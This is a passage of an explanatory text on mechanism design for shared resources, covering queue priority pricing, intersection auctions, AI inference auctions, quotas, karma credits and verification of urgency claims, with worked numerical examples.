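In a queue, the best order depends on how long each job takes as well as how urgent it is. Suppose one robot needs a charger for 30 minutes and loses 6 for every minute it waits, while another needs it for 5 minutes and loses 2 a minute. Serving the first robot first makes the second lose 30 × 2 = 60, while the reverse order makes the first lose only 5 × 6 = 30. The rule is to divide each job's loss per minute of waiting by its service time and start with the highest result, so the second robot goes first because 2/5 is more than 6/30. Elmachtoub, Kanoria and Tan (2026), in *Joint Service Depth and Priority Design in Queueing Systems*, trace this rule to work from 1956. Under the pivot payment, the second robot would pay 30, the loss it causes the first.

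In most queues, new jobs keep arriving. Kleinrock (1967), in *Optimum Bribing for Queue Position*, worked out how long customers wait if each offers a "bribe" before seeing the queue and goes ahead of everyone who offered less. If many different bribes are possible, a customer who pays x waits on average

W(x) = W₀ / (1 − ρ + ρB(x))²

where ρ is the share of time the server is busy, B(x) is the share of customers who pay less than x, and W₀ is the average time a new arrival waits for the job in progress to finish.

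Suppose the server is busy 80% of the time and jobs average one minute, with the random variation that queueing models usually assume. W₀ is then 0.8 minutes. On average, the highest payer waits 0.8 minutes, the middle payer 2.2 and the lowest payer 20. If everyone pays the same, everyone waits 4 minutes on average. The average across all customers is also 4 minutes when payments differ, so the bribes only move waiting from some customers to others. Kleinrock showed that moving it does the most good if more impatient customers always pay more. Lui (1985) later worked out what self-interested customers would bid.

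The server can also post a price for each class of service. Mendelson and Whang (1990), in *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Priority Pricing for the M/M/1 Queue*, derived prices at which users' own choices produce both the best order and the best number of jobs. The underlying principle is to charge each job for the waiting it causes others, and Dolan (1978) proved that such a price makes it best for users to reveal their true waiting costs. If all jobs have the same average length, the price for class i is

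pᵢ = Σⱼ λⱼ × cⱼ × ∂Wⱼ/∂λᵢ

Here λⱼ is the number of class j jobs that arrive per minute, cⱼ is the loss to each job per minute of waiting, and ∂Wⱼ/∂λᵢ is how fast the wait for class j jobs grows as the arrival rate of class i jobs rises. The sum covers every class.

In the queue above, 0.8 jobs arrive per minute. Suppose a quarter of them are urgent and lose 9 per minute of waiting, while the rest lose 1. Urgent jobs go first but don't interrupt a job in progress, so they wait 1 minute on average and ordinary jobs wait 5. As the urgent arrival rate rises, the urgent wait grows by 2.5 minutes per unit of arrival rate and the ordinary wait by 37.5, so the urgent price is 0.2 × 9 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 1 × 37.5 = 27. For ordinary arrivals, the waits grow by 1.25 and 31.25, so the price is 21.

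| Class chosen | Average wait | Price | Price plus waiting, urgent agent | Price plus waiting, ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 minute | 27 | 27 + 9 = 36 | 27 + 1 = 28 |
| Ordinary | 5 minutes | 21 | 21 + 45 = 66 | 21 + 5 = 26 |

Each agent does best in its own class. Priority saves 4 minutes, which is worth 4 to an ordinary agent and 36 to an urgent one, and it costs 6 more than basic service. Any price difference between 4 and 36 would lead each agent to choose its own class. The average loss from waiting is 6 per job, compared with 12 if everyone claimed to be urgent and the queue went back to order of arrival. The basic price is set high, at 21, to keep away jobs that are worth less than the delay they cause.

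To set these prices, the designer needs to know how many jobs of each kind arrive, how long they take, and what each kind loses by waiting, but not which agent is which. If the designer underestimates ordinary agents' losses, and they actually lose 2 a minute, the 4 minutes are worth 8 to them, so they will pay the extra 6 for priority.

These prices also allow a second, dishonest equilibrium. If everyone else claims to be urgent, an ordinary agent that admits it isn't waits 20 minutes instead of 4, so it would rather pay 6 to save 16 minutes. Hassin and Haviv, in *To Queue or Not to Queue*, call this kind of situation "follow the crowd", because an agent has more reason to do something when others do it, and note that it can have several equilibria. A price difference of 20 would rule out the dishonest equilibrium, but it would charge urgent agents for more delay than they cause.

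### Auctions at road junctions

Driverless cars could use prices to cross junctions without traffic lights. In early designs, a computer at the junction reserved a path for each car, often in order of arrival. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) proposes an auction instead, so that passage goes to those who value it most. *Agreement Technologies for Coordination in Smart Cities* (2024) gives the example of a business traveller on the way to a meeting, who probably minds a delay more than a student out for a drive.

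The computer divides the junction into small squares, and each car bids for all the squares it needs at the times it needs them. Suppose cars A and B are going straight ahead in opposite directions, and car C wants to turn across both their paths. A and B each bid 3, and C bids 5. C has the highest bid, but A and B can cross together for a total of 6, so they go first. Under the pivot payment, A pays 2, because the other two cars would have gained 5 without A's bid, when C would have gone first, and now gain only B's 3. B pays 2 for the same reason.

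Some designs use a simpler payment rule in which the winner pays its own bid, as in the system that *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) examines. A driver who would pay up to 9 but expects the other bids to be about 1 then has a reason to bid 2, and may lose to someone less urgent who bids 3. *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (2020) looks for payment rules under which drivers do best by bidding truthfully.

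Low bidders could also wait indefinitely in any such auction, according to the survey *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). By Kleinrock's formula for a simple queue, if cars arrive 25% faster than the junction can handle, the lowest-bidding fifth of drivers face an average wait with no upper limit, while the rest still get through. One response is a minimum bid that rises with demand and sends some traffic elsewhere. In the system with the simpler payment, each junction sets its own minimum, with no cap, and keeps the profit. Drivers who can't pay can then avoid an endless wait only by taking another route.

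### How agents can still gain by lying

The pivot payment discourages an agent from lying alone, but not from lying together with others. Suppose A and B, the two cars going straight ahead, each have a true urgency of 1, and C's is 5, so C should go first. If only A lies and claims 9, A and B go first, but A pays 4 to avoid a loss of 1. If A and B both claim 9, they go first and neither pays anything, because if either claim were removed, the other's 9 would still beat C's 5. C then loses 5, while A and B avoid a combined loss of only 2.

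If the computer had data showing that A and B had the same owner, it could treat them as one bidder and charge that owner the full 5. An agreement between strangers is harder to detect. Bidders can also collude by understating their urgency. When two agents with urgency 9 meet at the doorway, the winner normally pays 9, but if one agrees to claim 1, the other pays only 1 and they can share the saving.

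An agent that uses a large share of the resource can gain by understating its needs, even when acting alone. *Network Utility Maximization based on Incentive Mechanism for Truthful Reporting* (Gao, Zhao and Shen, 2019) studies a common method called dual pricing. A network's control centre announces a price per unit of capacity, users reply with how much they want, and the centre adjusts the price until demand fits supply.

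For example, suppose two users share 10 units of capacity. A little more capacity is worth 10 per unit to a user that has none, and this value falls by 1 for each unit the user already has. If both are honest, the price settles at 5 and each gets 5 units, which are worth 37.5 and cost 25, for a gain of 12.5. If one user acts as though its value started at 8, the price settles at 4. That user gets only 4 units, worth 32, but pays 16, so its gain rises to 16. The total value to both users falls from 75 to 74.

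Gao and colleagues proved that truthful reporting is best under dual pricing only if there is more than enough capacity or the user can't afford any. Otherwise, a user can gain by understating its urgency, because its reports change the price of everything it buys, which they don't under the pivot payment. They suggest replacing dual pricing with a VCG-type charge, under which the gain from lying shrinks as the centre's calculation converges.

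Posted queue prices could have a similar problem if one company sends most of the jobs. *Price and service discrimination in queuing systems* shows that customers choose the right class under its scheduling rule if service times are alike and each customer is too small to affect the queue, but a large fleet doesn't meet the second condition.

### Can a seller profit from making people wait?

A seller can sometimes earn more revenue by deliberately delaying the patient customers who use its ordinary service. Elmachtoub and colleagues credit Philipp Afèche with showing this in 2013.

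In the queue with two classes, suppose the seller already charges ordinary customers as much as they will pay, and urgent customers would pay a good deal more than they do now. The seller can then gain by delaying every ordinary job by one more minute, even though this makes nobody's service faster. The ordinary price has to fall by 1, but urgent customers now avoid 5 minutes of waiting instead of 4. The most they will pay on top of the ordinary price rises by 9, so the urgent price can rise by 8. There are three ordinary jobs for each urgent one, so the seller gains 8 − 3 = 5 on every four jobs.

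A slow server may also attract larger payments. Lui examined the economist Gunnar Myrdal's suspicion that corrupt officials delay their work for this reason, and pointed out that delay wouldn't obviously bring in more money, since some customers would leave. *Decentralized regulation of a queue* (1995) shows that bidding can produce the best order of service and the best number of customers if all their jobs follow the same pattern of service times. But the server's most profitable speed may be slower than the speed that is best overall, and is never faster.

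A seller can earn money from priority even when no customer is more urgent than another. Haviv and Winter (2020), in *An optimal mechanism charging for priority in a queue*, describe a scheme that offers each customer premium status at a randomly drawn price, and all of them buy it. When every customer has premium status, it doesn't put anyone ahead.

These are arguments against letting the owner of a bottleneck set prices for profit. A public operator could charge for delay without trying to maximise revenue, and a regulator could set a minimum standard for the ordinary service. Both would need to tell deliberate delay from ordinary congestion.

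### Priority for AI services

Companies that run large language models already sell faster answers, usually through two or three service tiers with fixed prices. In *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026) analysed how such tiers sort customers by how much they value speed. Using performance data for two generations of chips, they tested their condition for customers to sort themselves correctly and found that it held in 83% of 105 cases.

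Offering two tiers earned the seller 26–66% more profit than the best single tier when hardware costs were a large part of a request's value. When requests were worth much more than the hardware, everyone preferred the faster tier, so one tier was enough. The slower service in this model comes from cheaper hardware and from processing requests in batches, not from deliberate delay. The seller's higher profit doesn't show that customers are better off.

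A few fixed tiers can't distinguish between many degrees of urgency. Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Auctions*, instead let users bid for each request's place in the queue and charge them pivot payments. A server works faster when it handles requests with the same opening text together and reuses part of the computation, so the best order depends on shared text as well as bids. The auction keeps requests with the same opening text in one group and serves the group with the highest average bid first.

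In tests on one processor, when users' values were independent of each other, the auction raised the total value to users by 12–18.6% compared with an equally fast order that ignored bids. It achieved about 80% of the value of strict bid order, but strict bid order made the average request wait up to 12 times as long for its answer to begin. The values were artificial and the simulated users bid honestly, so the tests measure the benefit of a better order, and only the theory supports the claim that the auction encourages honest bids.

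That theory covers one batch at a time. A user with a fixed monthly budget may run out of money early if it bids its true value in every batch. Harris and colleagues therefore designed a program that scales down a user's bids when the user is spending too fast. When simulated users relied on it, total value fell by about 10% on average. The auction charges each user for all its requests jointly, but Harris and colleagues leave collusion between users as an open problem.

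Elmachtoub and colleagues found a case in which no price list can produce the best order. An AI provider can choose how much computation to spend on each request. If most customers are patient, it may be best to give them short computations, so they don't hold up the queue, and to serve them first because their jobs are short. But if this offer attracts patient customers, impatient ones will choose it too, because they value the shorter wait even more.

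When there are two types of customer and benefits rise in proportion to computation, the best price list still achieves at least 75% of what a fully informed planner could. In examples based on trials of a coding agent, where benefits weren't proportional to computation, the loss reached 53.4%. The conflict disappeared in a model with a continuous range of customer types and a separate amount of computation for each.

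Prices also become less reliable when an agent needs several services at once. Fast computing, for example, is of little use to an agent that then has to wait for its data. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026) warns that such dependencies can destabilize markets in which AI agents buy services from each other to meet deadlines.

### Allocation rules that learn

A program can learn from experience which requests to accept, but agents may then find lies that exploit what it has learned. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (Dehghan, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network that agents cannot exploit by lying. Tasks arrive one at a time, and each owner reports the task's value, its duration and the resources it needs. The program must accept or reject each task immediately, without knowing what will arrive next.

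The design has two parts:

1. The network's structure guarantees that a higher reported value never hurts a task's chances, and that a longer duration or larger demand never helps them. This stays true however training changes the network.
2. An accepted task pays the lowest value at which the network would have accepted it, given its other reports.

As with the pivot payment, an owner's stated value determines whether it gets the resource but not what it pays. Overstating the duration or demand can only raise the price. Understating them leaves the task unfinished, and the owner still has to pay.

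In simulations with four resources, the program achieved 97.8% of an upper limit calculated with full knowledge of future tasks. A simpler learned rule achieved 93.8%, and first come, first served 89.0%. Dehghan and colleagues chose this test because the simpler rule couldn't represent the best decisions. In some other tests, simpler or different networks did as well or better. Honesty depended on the design, and with an unrestricted network, owners could have profited by lying in 43% of the situations checked at the worst point in training. The guarantee assumes that the program can detect when each task arrives and that each owner uses the program only once.

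Repeated allocation gives agents another opportunity to misreport, because today's report can change tomorrow's price. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner that allocates a resource over many rounds within a long-run limit, such as an energy budget. Standard methods use a shadow price, an internal price that rises when the budget is running down too fast. Agents can inflate or withhold demand to move this price in their favour.

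Dai and colleagues combined three remedies. A pivot payment removes the immediate gain from lying. The planner also keeps the shadow price fixed for long stretches, so a lie takes time to have any effect. Occasional random rounds make an agent lose more by lying than it could still gain later. They proved that this combination has an equilibrium in which agents report almost truthfully in most rounds. Compared with a planner who knows the future, the total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Even with honest agents, no method could do much better without knowing in advance how demand varies.

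### Does willingness to pay measure need?

All these mechanisms can at best make agents honest about how much they would pay. Kleinrock noted in 1967 that the size of a customer's bribe would depend on wealth as well as on dislike of waiting. Suppose the agent with the soup in the two-agent example is so rich that money matters only a tenth as much to it as to the agent with the inhaler. The soup has an urgency of 1, so its agent will pay up to 10 to go first. The inhaler has an urgency of 9, but its agent will pay only 9. The rich agent therefore goes first without lying, even though the inhaler is more urgent.

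This objection is serious at a public junction or a hospital, but it matters less when bidders have similar budgets, as departments of one company might. Sharing the revenue equally among all users would leave many poorer people better off on average, but the soup would usually still go first. Defenders of prices can reply that wealth also buys priority where it isn't officially for sale, as it did with Tehran's ambulances, and that an open auction at least raises money for public use.

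A city could also exempt emergencies from the auction by giving ambulances a credential and letting everyone else bid. This protects people whose needs an authority can recognise in advance, but not the parent with a choking child. Alternatively, agents could bid with something the rich can't buy more of, such as karma, and all start with the same amount.

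## Can a limited supply of claims do the work of money?

Suppose each agent in the two-agent example may claim an urgency of 9 at most 12 times in 48 rounds. Under this quota, a rich agent and a poor one get the same number of urgent claims.

An agent with urgency 1 still gains 0.5 by claiming 9, but it then has one fewer claim of 9 for later. If it runs out before a round in which its urgency is 9, it misses a gain of 4.5. Neither gain depends on what the other agent claims, so the agent does better to save its claims of 9 for urgent rounds. The quota makes each agent rank its own rounds, much as a browser ranks its own requests.

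Some loss remains because the number of truly urgent rounds varies. It averages 48 × 1/4 = 12, with a standard deviation of √(48 × 1/4 × 3/4) = 3. An agent with 15 urgent rounds must claim an urgency of 1 in three of them. An agent with only 9 has three spare claims and may as well use them in ordinary rounds near the end. On average, these mismatches reduce the yield from 4.5 to 4.30.

The loss shrinks over longer periods because chance differences grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Quadrupling the number of rounds only doubles the standard deviation.

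| Rounds | Urgent claims allowed | Standard deviation of urgent rounds | Standard deviation as a share of all rounds | Average yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 12 | 3 | 6.3% | 4.30 |
| 192 | 48 | 6 | 3.1% | 4.40 |
| 4,800 | 1,200 | 30 | 0.6% | 4.48 |

A quota of the wrong size does more damage. If the agents get 24 claims for 48 rounds, then after about 32 rounds they have as many claims left as rounds, so they both claim 9 in every remaining round and the average yield is about 4. If they get only 6, they run out about halfway through, and the average yield is about 3.75.

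### Linking many decisions

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved that quotas can work for a very wide range of group decisions. In their mechanism, agents face the same kind of decision K times and report their preferences each time. The frequencies of an agent's reports must match those the designer expects, so an agent that is urgent a quarter of the time must report urgency in a quarter of the decisions. The mechanism then treats the reports as true.

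As K grows, there is an equilibrium in which agents lie only when the quota forces them to, and their average results approach what they would get if everyone were honest. The other equilibria lead to the same average results. Jackson and Sonnenschein put the share of forced lies at roughly 1/√K, the same rate at which the standard deviation in the table shrinks. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a bound in the original paper's definition of approximate truthfulness, but the theorem still holds.

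The theorem also guarantees honest agents some protection from dishonest ones. In the two-agent example, an honest agent avoids an average loss of about 2.15 per round over 48 rounds even if the other agent uses its 12 claims purely out of spite, because the other agent can't tell which rounds to spoil. Groups that collude gain almost nothing when K is large. With more than two agents, this requires an extra safeguard. The mechanism checks for groups whose reports fit together in ways that chance wouldn't explain, and replaces those reports with random ones.

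The proof assumes that the designer knows how often each agent has each preference, and that preferences are independent between agents and from one decision to the next. In a hospital, an outbreak could make every robot's deliveries urgent in the same week, and the robots would run out of claims when they needed them most.

Agents also need patience if decisions are spread over time. Suppose an agent values each round 5% less than the one before. A gain of 4.5 that is 48 rounds away is worth only about 0.38 to it, so it would rather use the claim now for a gain of 0.5.

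### Do people use a quota sensibly?

Engelmann and Grimm (2012; working paper 2008), in *Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences*, tested the idea in the laboratory. Two players always disagreed about which version of a joint project to choose. A player's preferred version was worth either 30 or 60 pence to them, with equal probability, and only that player knew which. Each player stated a weak or a strong preference; the stronger statement won, and a coin toss settled ties.

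Two honest players could expect 26.25 pence each per round, while two who always claimed a strong preference could expect 22.5 each. But a player who always claimed one against an honest partner could expect 33.75. Over 40 rounds with randomly changing partners, players overwhelmingly exaggerated. When the experimenters limited each player to 20 strong claims, they achieved nearly all of the possible improvement.

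Engelmann and Grimm also tested whether people would develop a quota by themselves. Players couldn't check any single claim, but they could retaliate against a partner who claimed a strong preference too often. In one version, the same two players stayed together for all 40 rounds. In another, players met at random within groups of four and could see everyone's past claims. Neither version made people significantly more honest, but letting players in groups of four choose their partners did, since someone who exaggerated might be left with fewer projects.

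The main obstacle seems to have been coordination. Both players had to see the benefit of restraint and tacitly agree on how many strong claims were acceptable. An official quota sets that number for them.

### How karma works

A fixed quota allows only two levels of urgency in this example, and an agent that runs out early must wait for the next period. Under **karma**, agents bid non-tradable credits for priority and can earn them back. The model by Elokda and colleagues works like this:

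1. Each agent has a balance of credits. Suppose everyone starts with 9.
2. When two agents meet, each makes a sealed bid of any whole number up to its balance. The higher bidder goes first, and a coin toss settles ties.
3. The winner pays its bid, and the other agent pays nothing.
4. The payment goes into a pool, which the system divides equally among all the agents. In a simpler version, the winner pays the agent that yielded.

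Suppose 20 agents meet in ten pairs and the winners pay a total of 40 credits into a pool that is shared equally, so each agent receives 2. An agent that won with a bid of 6 goes from 9 credits to 5, and the agent that yielded to it goes from 9 to 11. That agent can now outbid the winner if they meet again. The total number of credits stays the same, so the system can run indefinitely.

Agents can't buy or sell credits, because that would let wealthy agents buy priority. Elokda and colleagues note that tradable road permits compensate people who give up their place but still favour the wealthy. The drawback of banning trade is that credits have no value outside the system, so agents must work out what they are worth.

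An agent's karma bid depends on its urgency, its karma balance and how soon it expects to need priority again. So the bid doesn't measure urgency directly, but the order of service will still be good if urgent agents usually outbid the others.

Elokda and colleagues proved that the system always has a stationary equilibrium, in which the spread of balances stays the same over time, but they left open whether there is only one. In their calculations, patient agents came close to the best possible order of service, and turns were shared much more evenly than under a planner who always served the more urgent agent.

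Karma works badly if agents don't care about the future, because each then bids its whole balance every time. If winners give their credits to the agents that yield, one agent at a time ends up with all the credits, and the rest have to toss coins for priority. Dividing the winners' credits among everyone prevents this and preserves some turn-taking.

### What if some agents are urgent more often?

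Elokda and colleagues also calculated what happens when some agents have high urgency 10% of the time and others have it more often. The table shows how often agents in the second group win.

| Share of agents that are urgent more often | How often they are urgent | Wins under karma | Wins if an all-knowing planner decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% of the time | 47.3% | 54.5% |
| 10% | 50% of the time | 43.6% | 68.0% |
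| 50% | 20% of the time | 47.4% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 50% of the time | 46.2% | 60.0% |

Under karma, agents that are often urgent win slightly less than half the time. A likely reason is that everyone receives the same number of credits from the pool, but these agents win more of their turns with high bids, so they spend more credits on each turn they win.

A limited supply of credits can be seen as protection against exaggeration. An agent that acts as though its needs were always urgent gets no extra credits, so it can't take more than its share for long, and nobody has to check whether those needs are real.

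It can also seem unfair to agents with greater needs. If one hospital robot carries emergency blood half the time and another mostly carries laundry, it makes little sense for the first to win less often. Elokda and colleagues reply that urgency in their model is mainly for comparing one agent's needs at different times and is less suited to comparing different agents.

A designer could give the blood robot a larger share of the pool. But if extra credits go to agents that say they are often urgent, agents gain by exaggerating again. Engelmann and Grimm raise the same problem with quotas, since a party that claims to care about almost everything may negotiate a bigger one. A hospital can avoid this because it knows which robots carry blood. A city dividing credits among competing delivery companies would find it harder, and equal shares may be the best it can do.

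### An experiment with 400 people

In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) tested the system on 400 people in the United States recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. They split the participants into 20 groups of 20. After five practice rounds, each group played 50 rounds in which a computer paired its members randomly and anonymously. Everyone began with 9 credits and could hold at most 18. Winning a round added the player's urgency to their score, and higher scores earned more money.

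In half of the groups, urgency was 1 or 5 with equal probability. In the other half, it was 9 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, as in the two-agent example. In half of the groups of each kind, agents could bid any whole number up to their balance. In the rest, they could bid only zero or half their balance, rounded down.

The table compares the groups' scores with the average they would have got from a coin toss. The last column shows the improvement from always serving the more urgent person.

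| Urgency | Bids allowed | Average improvement | Range across five groups | Largest possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 | Zero or half | 5.1% | 2.1% to 9.7% | 33% |
| 1 or 5 | Any | 5.4% | 0.8% to 9.1% | 33% |
| 1 or 9 | Zero or half | 10.7% | 3.3% to 17.3% | 50% |
| 1 or 9 | Any | 8.3% | −0.9% to 13.5% | 50% |

All but one of the groups did better than a coin toss, but overall they achieved less than a fifth of the possible improvement. Groups with the same urgencies as the two-agent example had an average yield of about 3.3, out of a possible 4.5. The choice of bidding scheme made no significant difference, although bids were more predictable when people had only two choices.

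Elokda and colleagues report that about 90% of participants did better than under random allocation. The researchers ranked the participants, divided them into tenths, and compared each tenth with the same tenth in simulated coin tosses. Participants could therefore count as doing better even if they scored below what they could have expected from coin tosses. The second-worst tenth, for example, typically scored 13% below that expectation, but its counterpart under coin tosses scored 20% below. The researchers chose this comparison after registering a different measure of fairness in advance, which they dropped because equally bad results for everyone would have counted as fair.

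Only the worst tenth of participants did worse under karma than under coin tosses, and that tenth included most of the 23 people who had stopped playing, for whom the computer bid zero. Without these dropouts, the worst tenth did about as well as under coin tosses. Simple turn-taking was a tougher comparison, but about 80% of participants still did better under karma.

The main error was bidding too much when urgency was low. The median bid was 3 credits in ordinary rounds and 4 in urgent ones, and the worst-performing tenth bid about the same in both. But overbidding doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because much of the bidding was erratic and some of the best players also overbid in ordinary rounds. Bidding too little in urgent rounds was more clearly harmful. People whose bids were within one credit of the equilibrium on average did almost as well as the theory predicts.

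Training or motivation may make a big difference. When 28 graduate students in a game theory class played the version with urgencies of 1 or 5 and free bidding, their median improvement was 37%, compared with 13% for the online participants. The students came close to the equilibrium prediction, but their result may not apply to road users, most of whom haven't studied game theory.

The researchers also simulated quotas of the wrong size, with about half or twice the right number of claims. These achieved about half of the possible improvement, well above what real people achieved with karma. The simulated players made no mistakes, so the comparison favours quotas. But Engelmann and Grimm's real players also did very well with a quota of the right size. When a designer knows roughly how often people are urgent, a quota may be the better choice because it is easier to use.

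### Guarantees against hostile bidders

An agent can use an equilibrium to predict how it will fare if the others behave sensibly, but some may be careless or work together against it. Lin, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem*, designed a mechanism that protects an agent in both cases. They give the example of university laboratories sharing a scientific instrument.

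Each laboratory has an agreed share of the instrument's time and a budget of bids proportional to that share. A laboratory with a 10% share, for example, can bid in slightly more than 10% of the rounds. Each bid counts against the budget whether or not it wins. If several laboratories bid in the same round, the mechanism picks one at random, using probabilities set in advance.

The benchmark is what a laboratory would get if it always had the instrument in its favourite rounds, up to its share. If every laboratory bids only in those rounds, each gets at least 63% of the benchmark, and none gains noticeably by doing anything else when there are many rounds. A laboratory that follows this plan gets at least about half of the benchmark even if all the others collude against it.

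Lin and colleagues describe an earlier mechanism that shows how a guarantee of one half can arise. Suppose there are 100 rounds, the agents have 100 credits between them, and the winner of each round must spend at least 2. The others can then win at most 50 rounds, however they cooperate, so they can't block more than half of the rounds an agent wants.

With only two agents, Lin and colleagues' guarantee is stronger. In the two-agent example with equal shares, each agent bids in all its urgent rounds and a third of its ordinary ones, or half of all rounds. It wins whenever the other agent doesn't bid and half the time when it does, so it wins 3/4 of the rounds it bids in. Its average is 3/4 × (1/4 × 9 + 1/4 × 1) = 1.875, whatever the other agent does. This is less than the 2.15 the quota guaranteed but more than the 1.5 from a coin toss. The designer doesn't need to know how often either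 agent is urgent.

A simpler rule gives the resource to whichever bidder has won least so far, relative to its share. It also guarantees about half of the benchmark, but Lin and colleagues cite a finding that, even with two agents, it has no equilibrium in which each agent bids whenever its urgency exceeds some fixed level.

### Learning what a credit is worth

Software could help with the bidding that the online participants found difficult. Berriaud, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *To Spend or to Gain*, propose a simple rule for commuters who bid karma to use a fast road. Those who win pay the highest losing bid, and everyone shares the payments equally. The rule bids

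b = v / μ

where v is what priority is worth to the commuter that day and μ is an estimate of what a credit is worth. After each round, it adjusts the estimate:

new μ = μ + ε × (credits paid − credits received)

The number ε sets how fast μ adjusts. Suppose μ is 0.1 and priority is worth 0.6, so the commuter bids 6. The commuter wins, pays 5 credits and gets 2 back. If ε is 0.01, μ rises to 0.13, and the commuter bids 4.6 the next time priority is worth 0.6. A commuter who keeps yielding receives more than they pay, so μ falls and their bids go up.

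Berriaud and colleagues proved that, in the long run, this rule is close to the best possible against others whose bids follow a stable pattern. If everyone uses the rule, their estimates stabilize. Everyone using it is also an approximate equilibrium if there are many users and so many separate auctions that any two users rarely meet. These results depend on technical conditions, such as everyone always having at least some use for the fast road.

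The rule needs many users because a commuter who expects to lose can raise their bid to make the winners pay more, and then collect a share of the extra payment. Pivot payments have the same problem if the money goes to the agent that waits. With thousands of commuters, each one's share is too small to matter much.

Elokda and colleagues suggest that people decide only whether a trip is worth a bid and let software choose the amount.

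### Food banks that bid with shares

American food banks already use a system much like karma to distribute donated food. The economist Canice Prendergast described it in a 2022 article, which Elokda and colleagues summarise in their report on the experiment. Food banks bid for donations with a currency called shares. The highest bidder pays its bid, and at the end of each day the system redistributes all the shares the winners paid.

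The currency lets a food bank express needs that a central office might not know about. A food bank with a warehouse full of potatoes can pass up the next load and save its shares for cereal. Prendergast considered other payment rules that might have worked better in theory, but the organisations running the system strongly preferred to have winners pay what they bid, because that rule was easy to understand.

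According to Elokda and colleagues, the system greatly increased food banks' participation and moved donations more freely. This is encouraging evidence that an artificial currency can work outside the laboratory. But food banks are a favourable case because they bid regularly, have staff who can learn the system, and share a charitable purpose. They are also established organisations, so one could not easily pose as several.

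### Hoarders, newcomers and false identities

Very patient agents can save too much. In Elokda and colleagues' model, agents that value the future as much as the present bid 1 credit when urgent and nothing otherwise, however many credits they have. Other agents often run out of credits and can't bid even 1 when urgent. When half the agents were patient and half impatient, the patient ones built up larger balances and won somewhat more often.

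A tax on large balances mostly removed this advantage. The tax in the model was 0.005 times the square of the balance, so an agent with 10 credits paid 0.5 and an agent with 20 paid 2. The system then shared the proceeds equally. The experiment's limit of 18 credits also prevented hoarding, including by dropouts who kept receiving credits without spending any.

Newcomers are harder to deal with. The experiment had fixed groups, but robots and drivers come and go. If newcomers start with no credits, an ambulance on its first day has to yield to everyone. If they start with 9, an agent that has spent all its credits can leave and come back under another name to get 9 more.

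An agent can also register under several names at once. Suppose an agent in the two-agent example registers under two names and gets 24 urgent claims instead of 12 for the 48 rounds. If it uses the extra 12 in ordinary rounds, it gains 12 × 0.5 = 6, and the other agent loses 12 × 1.5 = 18. With four names, it can claim 9 in every round, as though there were no quota.

Under karma, each false account gets its own starting balance and its own share of the pool. The tax on hoarding makes this worse, because an agent with 20 credits pays 2 if it keeps them in one account but only 1 if it splits them between two.

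One remedy is to have winners transfer the credits they bid to the agents that yield, so that idle accounts receive nothing. In Elokda and colleagues' calculations, this worked about as well as a shared pool if agents were patient. But it makes the ban on trading easier to evade. An agent that wants to sell its credits can meet the buyer at a quiet time, bid its whole balance against the buyer's zero, and take cash in return.

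A city could instead allow one account per registered robot. The registration would be a credential, but it would only have to prove which robot was bidding, not that its delivery was urgent. A company could still register robots it hardly uses and collect their credits. To prevent that, the city could give credits only to robots that make deliveries, but then it would have to check the deliveries.

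## Can false claims be found out and punished?

Checking a delivery costs time and money, so a scheduler will want to check as few as it can. In the two-agent example, an agent with urgency 1 gains 0.5 on average by claiming 9. Suppose the scheduler checks a share q of all claims of 9, and an agent loses F if a check exposes its claim as false. Lying stops paying when

q × F > 0.5

With a penalty of 5, the scheduler has to check just over 10% of urgent claims. With a penalty of 50, it has to check just over 1%. If the checks are accurate, honest agents lose nothing, so rare checks with very large penalties look like the remedy that takes the least work.

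Penalties usually have a limit, though. A court may refuse to enforce a fine that is far larger than the harm, and a small company can't pay more than it has. If the penalty F can't exceed 1, the scheduler has to check more than half of all urgent claims to deter lying. If F is below 0.5, agents still gain by lying even when the scheduler checks every claim.

Suppose the only penalty is that a caught liar loses its turn. Against an honest partner, an agent with urgency 1 goes first 3/8 of the time if it tells the truth, and 7/8 of the time if it claims 9 and nobody checks. A liar that is checked therefore loses 7/8 on average, and q must be above 0.5 ÷ 7/8 = 4/7, or about 57%. The scheduler can save effort by checking only claims that are about to win. If agents are honest, an urgent claim wins in 7 of every 16 rounds, so checking 57% of those claims means about one check every four rounds.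 The penalty also grows with the stakes. If every urgency were a hundred times larger, a fixed fine would have to be a hundred times larger too, but the 57% threshold would stay the same.

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, worked out the fewest checks needed when penalties are capped. In their main example, students report their own scores on a home exam, from 0 to 1, and the teacher can retest some of them. Everyone gets a grade of at least γ, and a student who reports a higher score r faces a retest with probability

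(r − γ) / (r + ξ)

where −ξ is the lowest grade the teacher may give a liar. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a liar gets 0. The teacher then retests half of the students who report a perfect score and a third of those who report 0.75. A liar can expect exactly 0.5 on average whatever score it invents, and it could have had that without lying. If the teacher could give liars −1, the retest rates would fall to 1/4 and 1/7.

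Meir and colleagues proved that no other rule can improve on this trade-off between checks and overgenerous grades, as long as honesty is always a student's best choice and honest students never lose by it. Much of the saving in retests comes from the minimum grade. Without it, and with no grade below 0, the teacher would have to retest everyone who reported more than 0. Likewise, an agent with low urgency at the doorway has something to lose by lying only if admitting its low urgency would still give it some chance of going first.

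### What if the checks make mistakes?

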